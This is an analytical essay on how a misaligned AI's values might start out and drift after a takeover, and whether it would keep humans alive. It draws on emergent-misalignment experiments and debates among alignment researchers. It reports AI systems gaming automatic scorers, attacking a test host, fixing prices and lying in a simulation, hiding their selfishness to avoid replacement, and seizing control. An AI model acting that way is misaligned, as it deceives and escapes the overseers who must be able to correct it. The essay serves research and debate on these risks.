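In space, whether competition decides which values last depends on whether defenders usually beat attackers. If they do, whoever settles a star first can keep it, and can keep their original values by protecting them against copying errors. Competition would then affect only the race to settle stars. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident many people are that defenders would win. A commenter on his talk puts the chance at perhaps 80%, and estimates that letting locusts compete freely would reduce the future's expected value by about 20%.

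The same commenter worries about a race to launch the first probes, in which an AI that stopped to reflect on its values might arrive second everywhere. But if only a handful of AIs could launch at all, luck would matter a great deal in who went first, and the result would be weak evidence of which values were fittest.

The alternative is to prevent the race. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require much control over competition, such as a ban on creating locusts or limits on settling space. He finds this frightening because the same powers could produce tyranny or stagnation. A misaligned AI that ruled alone would also have reason to use those powers, since locusts would consume its wire too. Competition would then no longer shape its values, but they would be no closer to human ones.

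### Cooperation that leaves humans out

Natural selection can produce cooperation as well as ruthlessness. Vampire bats feed members of their group that found no blood that night, and humans often help strangers. AIs that compete for a long time might also evolve to cooperate, so Hendrycks asks whether the usual causes of cooperation would lead them to cooperate with people.

Helping others can be worthwhile if the benefit they are likely to return exceeds the resources used to help them. Suppose an AI uses 100 units of energy to rescue another AI that would return 150 units if the occasion arose, and there is an 80% chance that it will. The expected return is 120 units, so the rescue is worthwhile. If a human city could return only 1 unit for the same help, the rescue wouldn't be worthwhile even if the return were certain. AIs about as capable as people could gain from cooperating with them,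 but much more capable AIs would gain very little. Hendrycks draws a comparison with ravens, with which people rarely cooperate.

An AI might also treat people well for the sake of its reputation, so that other AIs would trust it. This works only if the other AIs think that kindness to humans predicts kindness to AIs, and they might not, just as people seldom refuse to do business with someone for eating beef.

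Kinship can also lead to altruism. Under the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative when the relative's gain, multiplied by how closely related the two are, exceeds what the helper loses. Identical copies of an AI are as closely related as possible, so selection should favour a copy sacrificing itself whenever another would gain more than it lost. Hendrycks says that people are far more closely related to cows than to AIs. This comparison may not hold for language models, since he defines kinship by shared information, and they absorb a huge amount of it from human writing. But AIs could copy that information faster and more accurately than humans can, so keeping humans alive would do little to spread it.

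Groups of cooperators can also outcompete groups of selfish individuals. This would benefit humans only if groups of AIs did better with humans than without them, and Hendrycks doubts that they would. Competition between groups can make outsiders worse off. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their own troop and attack other troops.

The most hopeful possibility is a general rule against preying on the weak. Any AI might fall behind its rivals one day, so many AIs could want such a rule to protect themselves, and excluding humans might set a precedent for excluding weaker AIs. This argument is strongest if AIs range in ability from roughly human level upward, because there would be no obvious place to draw a line. If all the AIs were far more capable than humans, they could limit the rule to AIs. Hendrycks notes that people who imagine designing a fair society without knowing who they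 will be in it rarely consider that they might be a cow.

Very unequal partners sometimes depend on each other. The algae that live inside corals give their hosts up to 90% of the organic material they make in exchange for shelter and nutrients. Hendrycks suggests that people could build AIs that need human wellbeing to function properly. He expects evolution to remove this dependence eventually, because AIs could do things more efficiently without people, and the first lineage to lose it would save the resources it had been using on humans.

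## How far from human values a misaligned AI would start

Competition and reflection can only act on values that AIs already have, so drift depends heavily on what the AI wants when it takes over. People who disagree about drift often have very different AIs in mind.

### Why the start matters

In the model with 20 yes-or-no traits, if nothing steers the drift, an AI that starts with 19 human-like traits has about 13 on average after 20 changes, while one that starts with 10 still has about 10. If an AI's values freeze early, they depend mostly on where they started.

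An influence that draws an AI's values toward human-compatible goals can make its starting values matter less, but only if the AI starts within that influence's range. If there were moral facts that motivated every capable mind, they would influence a capable AI wherever it started. Other influences work only on AIs that start close enough to human values, so two AIs with nearly the same starting values could end up with different ones if only one of them was within range.

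Most writers have one of four starting points in mind:

1. An arbitrary goal. The AI wants paper clips, and people don't figure in its goals at all.
2. A fixation on scores or finished tasks. The AI wants whatever its training rewarded, such as a high mark from an automatic grader.
3. A human-like villain. The AI wants power, admiration or revenge, as some people do.
4. A near miss. The AI cares about people but has part of it wrong. For example, it might be too sure that it knows what is good for them.

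The forces that might act on an AI's values would affect these four very differently:

| Start | Human writing | Reflection | Moral facts, if any | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary goal | Only through successors that train on it | No concern for people to build on | Only if they motivate any capable mind | Removes the goal if it slows growth |
| Scores or tasks | Weak, since rewards have already overridden it | Might build on leftover human habits | Only if they motivate any capable mind | Keeps the goal if high scorers multiply |
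| Villain | Stronger, since the same text describes better characters | Could soften the malice or make it more consistent | Might work as they do on bad people | Favours ambition over spite |
| Near miss | Strong | Strong if the AI wants correction | Strong if the AI wants to do what is right | Removes the concern if it slows growth |

### Bad code and bad character

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered by accident what they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers praised dictators, recommended crimes or called for the enslavement of humans. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and they counted an answer as misaligned if it scored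 below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports rates of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

Training on bad advice has the same effect. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

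Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, without showing it any examples. Each reward was a single number and contained no description of a villain, but the model still became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes took on a "bad boy" persona. They suggest that the training drew on something the model already contained.

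Smaller models do this too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good advice.

Training a model on wrong answers can make it misaligned even when those answers are harmless. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on wrong answers to maths problems, and its rate of misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more absurd. They found the same pattern with trivia, cooking and sports, and they think it happens because the model learns to say things it doesn't believe.

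In one experiment, a model was taught 12 false versions of recent news events in two ways. One set of training answers asserted the false fact without admitting it was false. The other set came from a detailed story about a world in which the fact was true. The story made the model believe the false fact more and produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. If the result holds more widely, a ruling AI could accidentally damage its successor's values by training the successor on claims it could tell were false.

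### A character from the training data

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic, offers an explanation that would place a misaligned AI among human characters. On this account, a language model learns to write many characters, real and fictional, during pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Each training example is then evidence about what the assistant is like. Someone who slips security flaws into code unasked is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code moves the model toward malicious characters, who also say malicious things about other subjects. If the request asks for insecure code, writing it shows only that the assistant follows instructions, and the broad misalignment doesn't appear.

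Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and found one they called a toxic persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed such answers. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Vetter and colleagues strengthened a similar feature in one open model and got 62% misaligned answers, compared with 35% from fine-tuning. They searched a million web documents for text that activated such features and found many stories about villains and domination.

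Before any harmful training, Nadaf measured how a 14-billion-parameter model's internal activity on identical answers differed when a prompt described the speaker as reckless rather than careful. Removing this difference throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model raised them to as much as 45.4%. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on, so it may have blocked more than the reckless character.

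If Marks and colleagues are right, dangerous behaviour should come mostly from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, and rarely from alien drives. This would support the hope that human writing can bring a misaligned AI back toward human values, because the AI could easily adopt a better character. Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

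If 200 examples can repair a model's character, a few might ruin it again. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), much of the apparent quick repair came from the repair examples having different answer lengths. Once the lengths matched, models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Such a process could pass through every kind of human-like character without settling on a good one.

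### Is it really a villain?

Other researchers doubt that training switches the model to an evil character. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation. After training, closer questions tended to get more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When the researchers told models to act evil, distance made no such difference. Putting the same training content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, roughly halved the misalignment on average. On this view, the model extends what it learned to similar questions, and a question far enough away would get a normal answer.

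Vetter and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the human-written documents that most strongly activated the misalignment features. This did not reliably make the models misaligned, as would be expected if villains in the training text were the whole explanation. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did make them misaligned, so the format or the machine-written phrasing seems to matter as well as the subject.

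Training on harmless but odd data can have a similar effect. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, reports misalignment rates of 5.88% after training on unusual aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on a taste for things like toilet humour, close to the 4.01% that other researchers got with deliberately bad code. Odd taste isn't obviously a sign of malice, so the idea that the model treats its training data as evidence of a malicious character explains this result poorly, although evidence of a strange character might explain it better. The control that first suggested a role for intent, insecure code framed as teaching material, doesn't always prevent misalignment either. In Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs, code with that framing produced misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the same code without it.

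Rates like these depend heavily on how they are measured. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the rate shifted substantially when identical answers were scored with different judges or thresholds. It also describes the cause of narrow training's broad effects as contested. The experiments give decent evidence that a model's bad behaviour uses concepts and patterns learned from human writing, but much weaker evidence that the model has become a particular kind of person with lasting goals.

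They are even weaker evidence about an AI that has taken over. A model that says it wants to enslave people is easy to catch, and its makers would retrain it, so an AI that took power would more likely be one whose faults had not shown up in conversation.

An AI that starts with a villain's values might also be worse for people than one that starts with an arbitrary goal, even if the villain's values are closer to human ones. An AI whose goal was to make wire would have no reason to hurt people except to get them out of the way. A villain might keep people alive in order to rule them, which would meet the first standard of human-compatibility and fail the second. Drift that made the villain less cruel would help people, but drift that made it lose interest in them might not, if that interest was all that kept them alive.

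### A "goodness" direction

The same experiments also give some reason for hope, because if one bad habit brings others with it, one good habit might too, and a developer who got a few things right might get many others without extra work. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept this as minor good news and expect it to make relatively weak AIs more useful than they had thought.

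They give two reasons why it wouldn't carry over to a superintelligence. The first is that the model's concept of "goodness" is probably only a correlate of actual goodness. It might, for example, give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths, and a superintelligence that maximized this correlate would probably not produce a good result. This is the fragility argument again, and it matters less if survival is enough.

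Their second reason is that an AI can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it. They point out that ChatGPT will say that people in a psychotic state shouldn't be encouraged in their delusions, yet it has encouraged them. In their view, what matters is the machinery that selects which character to show. The steering experiments partly answer this, since strengthening or weakening one feature changed how the models answered. But the researchers set the feature from outside, and nobody has shown that a model would keep such a feature switched on by itself as it grew more capable and its circumstances changed.

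### Scores and finished tasks

Companies increasingly train models by reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks, which could make an AI care about the grade. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while being tested on their hacking skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding the test's automatic scorer. They also concluded that agents joined the attack although they realised it was unethical, partly because they were inclined to help their peers.

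The AI's behaviour is closer to that of students who break into an office to see the mark scheme than to that of a tyrant. Marks and colleagues mention a similar case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximise the profits of a simulated business and fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. In both cases the AI pursued an ordinary aim with too few limits, and neither case shows what it would want if nobody had set it a task.

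Researchers disagree about whether cheating for scores spreads into general malice. Wang and colleagues found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment, in models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite other experiments in which cheating did spread, including one that used a company's production training. If cheating doesn't spread, a score-fixated AI might keep many human-like habits that reflection could build on.

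Marks and colleagues describe how an AI could pursue a score without any of the characters it plays wanting it. If a company rewarded a model for keeping users talking, the model might learn a simple routine that tries one character after another until the user seems interested. Each character could be sincere while the system as a whole pursued engagement. Marks and colleagues would expect people to be able to predict the goal of such a crude routine easily from the training. If so, the AI's starting point would be predictable, though odd.

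*The Persona Selection Model* leaves open how well its account will hold as reinforcement learning grows. Reinforcement learning can create goal-seeking behaviour without human examples, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go from nothing. However, the paper reports no noticeable decline in how well its account held during 2025, when companies greatly expanded post-training. A commenter on the forum copy compares the paper with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. In that scenario, later training eventually uses more computing power than pretraining did and distorts the AI's existing character. An AI that started as a decent assistant could then change a great deal before it took over.

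If an AI fixated on scores took control, its goal would become ambiguous, because nobody would be left to set its tasks. The AI would have to decide what it had wanted all along. If it wanted a high number stored in a certain place in memory, it could write the number in and spend its resources protecting the machine. If it wanted to finish tasks, it might invent more of them. If it wanted the approval of the people who scored it, it would have to keep some people around, although it might not let them score it honestly. Small differences in training that no test had detected could determine which of these it chose, so even a single AI might have more than one possible starting point.

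### Paper clips as a story

When Anthropic's researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paper clips. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that anything in training had rewarded this. The model represented the assistant as an AI and filled in the secret that AIs usually have in stories. Making paper clips is a famous example of an alien goal, and the model took it from human culture.

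This is a reason not to be quick to treat a model's strange statements as signs of strange goals, but it doesn't show that strange goals never arise. Salib's wire-bending AI got its goal from the reward, without reading about it. Marks and colleagues suggest that an AI might become less like a human character if its work had no human equivalent, such as interpreting genomic data or running machinery in hundreds of scattered factories. An AI that had taken over would have plenty of such work, so its later successors may be more likely than the first ruler to start with arbitrary goals.

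### The well-meaning ruler

Developers are trying to build an AI with good values, so if they narrowly fail, its values would start close to good ones. A small experiment suggests that training a model to play an assistant can spread the assistant's preferences beyond that role. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user, in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model liked and one it strongly disliked. The model completed the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the pretrained model that Anthropic had built it from usually produced the two results about equally often. Marks and colleagues don't think this settles whether the model has goals of its own apart from the assistant character.

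An AI that cared about people would have less reason to seize control from them, so a takeover is some evidence that the AI didn't start out caring about them. But an AI could also take over because it believed people would be better off under its rule. Power could also pass to AIs gradually, as people handed more and more decisions to systems that served them well, until people could no longer take back control. The AIs in charge might then start with values very close to human ones, and undirected drift would almost always make things worse.

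### The basin of attraction

An AI that starts with slightly wrong values might correct them. An AI that does value learning doesn't fully know what people want and has to find out. Bostrom discussed such systems in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose the AI wrongly believes that people care more about safety than freedom, and imposes strict rules. If it wants to do what people want, evidence that they resent the rules gives it a reason to change them. Its starting goals would not have to be exactly right, only close enough that it kept learning. The set of starting points from which this works is called a basin of attraction to alignment.

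*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* extends the idea to any capable AI that starts close enough, including one that nobody designed as a value learner, because such an AI could work out for itself that it ought to become one. The essay gives three conditions:

1. The AI must be willing to change its goals, and must stay willing after many changes. It needs some standard other than its present goals, since those will always favour keeping themselves.
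2. The changes must aim at what people value. The AI will easily understand that its makers want this, but it also has to care, so it must already be roughly aligned.
3. The changes must add up to progress, without carrying the AI out of the basin on the way. Working out human values and building them into an AI is a hard research project, so the AI and the people helping it must be very capable.

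An AI that guards its goals can still meet the first condition if its final goal is already to do what people would want after careful thought. It could keep that goal fixed while changing everything it believed about people. An AI whose values merely resemble human ones is in more danger from drift, because it has no reason to undo a small change in its values once it has happened. An AI that aims at whatever human values turn out to be can notice that it has become worse at predicting people and correct the problem.

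For AIs that don't already have that goal, the essay argues from purpose. A spider's web is for catching food, so a web with a hole in it ought to be mended. Similarly, the essay argues, an AI is for whatever its makers intended, or should have intended, so it ought to correct any of its goals that don't fit that purpose. On this view, self-interest makes sense for creatures that evolved but would be a defect in something people made.

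This argument seems unlikely to persuade an AI that didn't already care what its makers intended. Many people know that natural selection shaped them to leave descendants, yet use contraception without feeling that they are malfunctioning. The essay warns that a model trained on human writing may think of itself as a human would and reject the argument. So the writing that gives an AI human-like concern for others could also give it the self-interest that keeps it out of the basin.

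A partly selfish AI might also change over time. If it expected its makers to replace it once they saw what it wanted, it would have a reason to hide and protect its selfishness, and each successful deception would leave it more secure. Defenders of the basin can reply that an AI that mostly cared about people would see its slight selfishness as a flaw and remove it while it was still small. Both could be right if an AI below some level of selfishness would correct itself and an AI above that level would protect its selfishness.

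For example, suppose the tipping point is an even split between concern for people and concern for itself. Above it, each revision of the AI's values closes a fifth of the remaining gap to full concern for people. Below it, each revision removes a fifth of the remaining concern for people. After ten revisions, an AI that starts with 60% of its concern on people has about 96%, and one that starts with 40% has about 4%. An accidental loss of 11 points before the first revision would put the 60% AI below the tipping point. The basin, meaning the range of values above the tipping point, therefore protects an AI only if it is wide compared with a typical accidental change.

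The distance between an AI's values and human ones may not be the best guide to whether it is inside the basin of attraction. An AI that badly misunderstood human life could be inside if it sincerely wanted to learn and the people it ruled could still tell it that it was wrong. Another AI might agree with people on almost everything but be certain it was right about the rest and never change its mind.

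## How many possible goals would leave humans alive

An AI can be well outside any such basin and still let people live. The wire-bending AI that keeps ten thousand people in a sealed reserve has no interest in learning what they value, yet it meets the first standard of human-compatibility. Even if only a tiny share of possible goals would lead to a great future, the share that would let humans survive could be larger than the pessimist assumes.

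### The narrowest target

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse call a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best one people could reach if things went exceptionally well. They compare values using gambles, so a future falls short of half if getting it for certain would be worse than a coin toss between the best future and early extinction.

MacAskill and Moorhouse then describe a future that many people would gladly accept, in which a hundred billion people live free, happy and peaceful lives, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals hardly suffer. They think this future could still be well under half as good as the best achievable one, without anyone living in it noticing that anything was wrong. If value grows with the number of good lives, a civilisation that filled a galaxy could be worth billions of times as much as one that stayed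 in the solar system. The people in this future might also own digital minds and treat them as software, or let whoever first reached other star systems keep them.

Their toy model shows how quickly such flaws compound. It treats the value of a future as the product of five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future is worth about 0.03, and only about one in 1,300 reaches 0.5. One factor near zero leaves the future worth almost nothing, however high the others are, as the missing taste for novelty does in Yudkowsky's example.

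An AI could get population ethics, digital minds and the nature of happiness all wrong and still leave people alive, so survival doesn't depend on a product like this one. The difference between being killed and living out a decent life on Earth is enormous to someone alive at the time of a takeover, but very small when value is measured across galaxies.

### What sparing people would cost

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. This share is (*r*/2*D*)², where *r* is Earth's radius (6,400 km) and *D* is its distance from the Sun (150 million km). An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could keep Earth lit by leaving a gap that lets this share through and moving it as Earth orbits. A permanent gap all the way around the orbit would be simpler to maintain, but would give up about one part in 23,000 of the sunlight.

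A human body runs on roughly 100 watts, so eight billion people's bodies use 800 gigawatts, or about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

For a misaligned AI, the delay from keeping humans alive would probably matter more than the energy used. Waste heat from an industry on Earth using a hundred times as much energy as people use today would warm the planet by about 0.7 °C. An AI that wanted to expand as fast as possible would go far beyond that, so it would have to hold back to keep Earth habitable. Christiano guesses that this would delay it by about a month. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt similarly estimates that the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year.

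The loss from a month's delay depends on how much of the universe becomes unreachable in that time. The edge of the region a spacecraft could ever reach is about 16 billion light years away, and it moves inward by about one light year every year. A year's delay therefore puts about one part in five billion of the region's volume out of reach.

| Way of sparing people | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Moving gap in the collectors | 1 in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output |
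| Permanent gap around Earth's orbit | 1 in 23,000 of the Sun's output |
| Delaying expansion by a month | 1 in 60 billion of everything within reach |
| Keeping people only as computer copies | Perhaps 1 in a trillion of everything within reach |

The last figure is Greenblatt's, and he thinks it could be lower. For comparison, a trillionth of what humanity produces in a year is about $100.

### An AI that doesn't care at all

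Even if sparing humans would take very few of an AI's resources, the AI may not do it if it sees nothing to gain. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77, which is about the same fraction of his $170 billion fortune as Earth's share of the Sun's light. Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he can afford it, since he also has to want to.

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues against the usual reasons for thinking that an indifferent AI would leave people alone. Although the asteroids and the Sun hold far more energy than living things do, he says the AI could use both, and would burn the biosphere too if that yielded more energy than it took to collect. And even if people are no threat to a superintelligence themselves, he argues that those who have just built one might build another, and that killing them would be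 easier than guarding against whatever they made next.

That second answer looks weaker than the first. A commenter on the essay points out that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person using less energy than the person's own body does. An AI with no concern for people would still have to prefer using even that small amount of energy on guards.

People also can't count on trade to keep them safe. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. The argument assumes that the weaker country keeps its land. Suppose people can grow ten tonnes of grain in a field, need six to live on, and offer the other four to the AI. If the AI could take the field and get the equivalent of a thousand tonnes from it, it would lose by trading. Horses were better at pulling carts than at anything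 else, but that didn't protect them once cars arrived. Soares notes that the remaining horses are mostly there because some people like them.

An AI with modest wants might never surround the Sun, but Yudkowsky doubts that companies would stop after building one such AI. If a company's AI escaped to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, the company would count it as a failure and build another. He adds that even a lazy AI might find it easiest to get what it wants by building a servant that isn't lazy.

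Christiano, replying to Soares, accepts that an AI totally indifferent to humans could kill them but thinks other causes of death are more likely. Sparing people would take so few resources that even a tiny preference about whether they live would outweigh them. The argument then depends on whether the AI would have such a preference, and whether it would favor their survival.

### Caring a billionth

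Christiano set out his case in 2023, in reply to another of Soares's essays, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He defines kindness as caring, at least slightly, that whatever weak creatures exist get what they want. Humans kill cows when it serves another aim, but Christiano thinks that together they would devote much more than a millionth of their resources to the wishes of weaker beings. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, so he finds it odd to be confident that AIs will have a million times less kindness.

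He also argues that messy values make a trace of kindness more likely. Suppose an AI has 1,000 separate preferences, each with a one in a thousand chance of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is 63%, compared with 0.1% for a single preference. This assumes the preferences are independent, and an AI whose values all came from the same reward might have far fewer than 1,000 separate chances.

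According to Christiano, Yudkowsky replies that human kindness came from a long list of accidents. Early humans had to trade favours without being able to keep exact accounts, lived mostly among allies and relatives, and understood others by imagining themselves in their place. Aliens might have a 5% chance of going through something similar, and AIs almost none. Christiano thinks the length of the list weakens this argument. If ten unrelated accidents each made humans somewhat kinder, other minds probably had different accidents that made them kinder too. He adds that developers train AIs to imitate people who are often kind, and to seem kind. He concedes that an AI trained for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap would eventually lose it.

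The participants gave rough probabilities. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions of people. Soares wasn't sure he would go above 90% on people simply ending up dead. By the end of the exchange, he gave at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that a random misaligned AI would keep existing people around, though he expected it to warp them. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-in-three chance that it would kill everyone. He later lowered the 50% to about 20%.

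In his 2025 estimate, he gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive and a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, which leaves about a 70% chance that such a motive saves them. After adjusting for AIs that care a lot or don't want to expand quickly, he puts the chance that industrial expansion wipes people out at 15%. Deaths in the takeover itself and AIs that actively want people dead bring the chance of extinction to about 25%. On average, he expects about half of all people to die.

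A reader of the Redwood Research notes agrees with the structure of the estimate but gives only a 10% to 15% chance that the AI would care even a little. Replacing the notes' 85% with that figure lowers the overall estimate from 70% to about 10%. Nearly all the disagreement comes from this one guess about AI psychology, for which neither side has direct evidence.

### Cared for in the wrong way

Soares doubts that an AI with a small amount of concern for humans would have the right kind of concern. He says he might spend $5 to give all the fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship. Humans might likewise improve a weaker species instead of giving it what it wants. Another participant loathes factory farming and wishes chickens well, but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens in it.

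Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) worry in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might still change it, just as people who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children. The AI might grant every wish with no safeguards, until somebody wished for everyone's death. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

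Christiano replies that decent helpers ask the creatures what they want. He argues that most people would try something else if the creatures hated their help, and that people can respect the creatures' independence without first working out what the creatures would want after ideal reflection. A commenter adds that anyone afraid of harming an alien species by helping it could leave it alone.

An AI whose only concern was not to trample on existing creatures would seem to avoid most of the disasters on Yudkowsky and Soares's list, which happen because the AI gives people something or changes them. That concern also has fewer details to get wrong than a wish to make people flourish. An AI that only wanted to leave people alone might therefore be safer for them than one that took a strong interest in them.

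But Oliver Habryka, another participant in the 2023 exchange, expects even this simple concern to break down as a mind improves its concepts. Someone from an early civilisation might be shocked that later people spend nothing on the gods who live in the sky. The later people spend nothing because they no longer believe those gods exist. An AI might similarly decide that "existing weak creatures with preferences" was a confused category and turn its concern to an idealised human, which for a language model could be a mind well suited to producing internet text. Habryka calls that example very speculative.

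Greenblatt thinks most people, after long reflection, would still want to keep existing humans alive if those humans wanted to live. Another participant points out that an AI with any kindness would steer its reflection away from results it found horrifying. Habryka answers that the results would horrify him but not the AI.

### What a survivable goal needs

We can turn the dispute into a short list of conditions that an AI's goals must meet if people are to survive:

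1. The AI gives some weight to people who already exist, or has another reason to spare them.
2. It has no use for Earth, and no need for haste, that outweighs this reason.
3. It has no wish to hurt people or remake them.
4. The first three conditions keep holding as its goals change.

The second condition can fail even for an AI that cares about people. If it values each day 1% less than the day before, it loses 26% of everything by waiting a month, instead of one part in 60 billion. Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs would also gain less from a takeover, which takes time, and would be more willing to accept a deal with people. War between AIs is probably a greater danger. If two AIs' industries both double every month, the one that pauses for a month ends up half the size of its rival, so sparing people can put an AI too far behind its rival. Christiano thinks conflict among AIs is the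 most likely reason for people to die after a takeover.

People could also die because they fight back. *John Clark Levin's Shortform* argues that industry is unlikely to kill people while they stand by, because they would do so only if they were disempowered almost instantly. Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction.

On the third condition, a commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* asks why an AI with a trillionth of its values devoted to kindness wouldn't have another trillionth devoted to enjoying power over others. He says he might prefer death to the result. Christiano thinks training favors spite in AIs much less than evolution favored it in humans, because spite would rarely earn any reward. Greenblatt gives a 4% chance of extinction from AIs that actively want people dead. Models can take on villainous characters after narrow training on bad advice, which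 is a reason not to put that chance much lower.

If the conditions were independent, the chance of meeting all of them would be:

| Conditions that must all hold | Each has a 50% chance | Each has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 4 | 6% | 66% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 12% |

Christiano treats slight concern for existing people as close to a single condition, which makes survival look at least as likely as not. Yudkowsky and Soares treat caring "in the right way" as many conditions, which makes survival look very unlikely unless each one is very likely. Bare survival seems to require about four conditions. Decent lives require more, because the AI must also let people run their own affairs and have enough to live on. A mostly great future could require twenty or many more. Some of the four conditions for survival are also more likely to be met than others, since most goals include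 no wish to hurt anyone, but hardly any include a particular concern for people.

The fourth condition makes drift more dangerous than the table suggests. Human survival requires the AI's values to stay compatible with it throughout the drift, whereas a great future requires them to be right when they stop changing.

In the random walk over 20 yes-or-no traits, suppose survival depends on only one trait, which starts out right. After many changes, that trait has about a 50% chance of being right at any given moment. The chance that it has been right throughout is 60% after 20 changes and 8% after 100. An AI that starts out sparing people and keeps drifting is therefore likely to stop sparing them at some point, even though half of the possible trait combinations would let them survive.

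But sparing humans takes the most restraint at the beginning. Once the AI has spread to other stars, keeping Earth means giving up the light of at most one star, out of perhaps 10²⁰ within reach. If the AI's concern for humans fades slowly, it might still outweigh this sacrifice, which shrinks much faster. Greenblatt observes that organisations rarely get around to things that matter very little to them, and he counts this as a reason an AI might not act on a tiny wish to save people. Later, the same tendency could protect people, because dismantling one inhabited planet would also gain the AI very little.

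### Reasons that don't depend on caring

An AI that didn't care about people might spare them because it expected someone else to care. For example, it could keep people, or recordings of their brains, to sell to aliens it thought it might meet one day. Soares finds selling the recordings plausible, but he doesn't think this is what people mean when they hope to be left alone. The reader of Greenblatt's notes gives dealings with aliens a 5% to 10% chance. He thinks the aliens would have to care about losing humans in particular, rather than being just as pleased with a trillion other happy beings.

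The AI might also spare people in case it is being tested. Christiano suggests that humans who kept control of their future could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, then reward the ones that treat people well. Suppose an AI thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it is in such a test, and would gain 1% of a universe by passing. Its expected gain is one part in 100 million, ten times the billionth of everything it would give up to spare people.

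More exotic versions need no simulation. In acausal trade, two parties that can never communicate each do what the other would want, because each can predict how the other reasons. An AI might spare people here because it expects humans elsewhere to do something for its goals in return. In a related idea, an AI cooperates because its choice is evidence of what similar minds far away will choose. Soares says this has struck him as "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely. Habryka takes trade of this kind more seriously, but points out that it depends on some chance of humans solving alignment, since otherwise they would have nothing to offer.

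These reasons might survive drift better than kindness would. They would still apply if an AI that wants wire came to want castings, because a reward would advance either goal and a punishment would set it back. The reasons for guarding one's goals also hold for almost any goal. The reasons based on reward and punishment could disappear if the AI's way of making decisions changed, or if it became satisfied with what it already had.

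New evidence could also weaken these reasons for sparing people. After a million years without meeting an alien or noticing any sign of a test, an AI would probably think both less likely. By then, however, it would already have made most of the sacrifices needed to keep people alive.

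## Where language models' values settle over long runs

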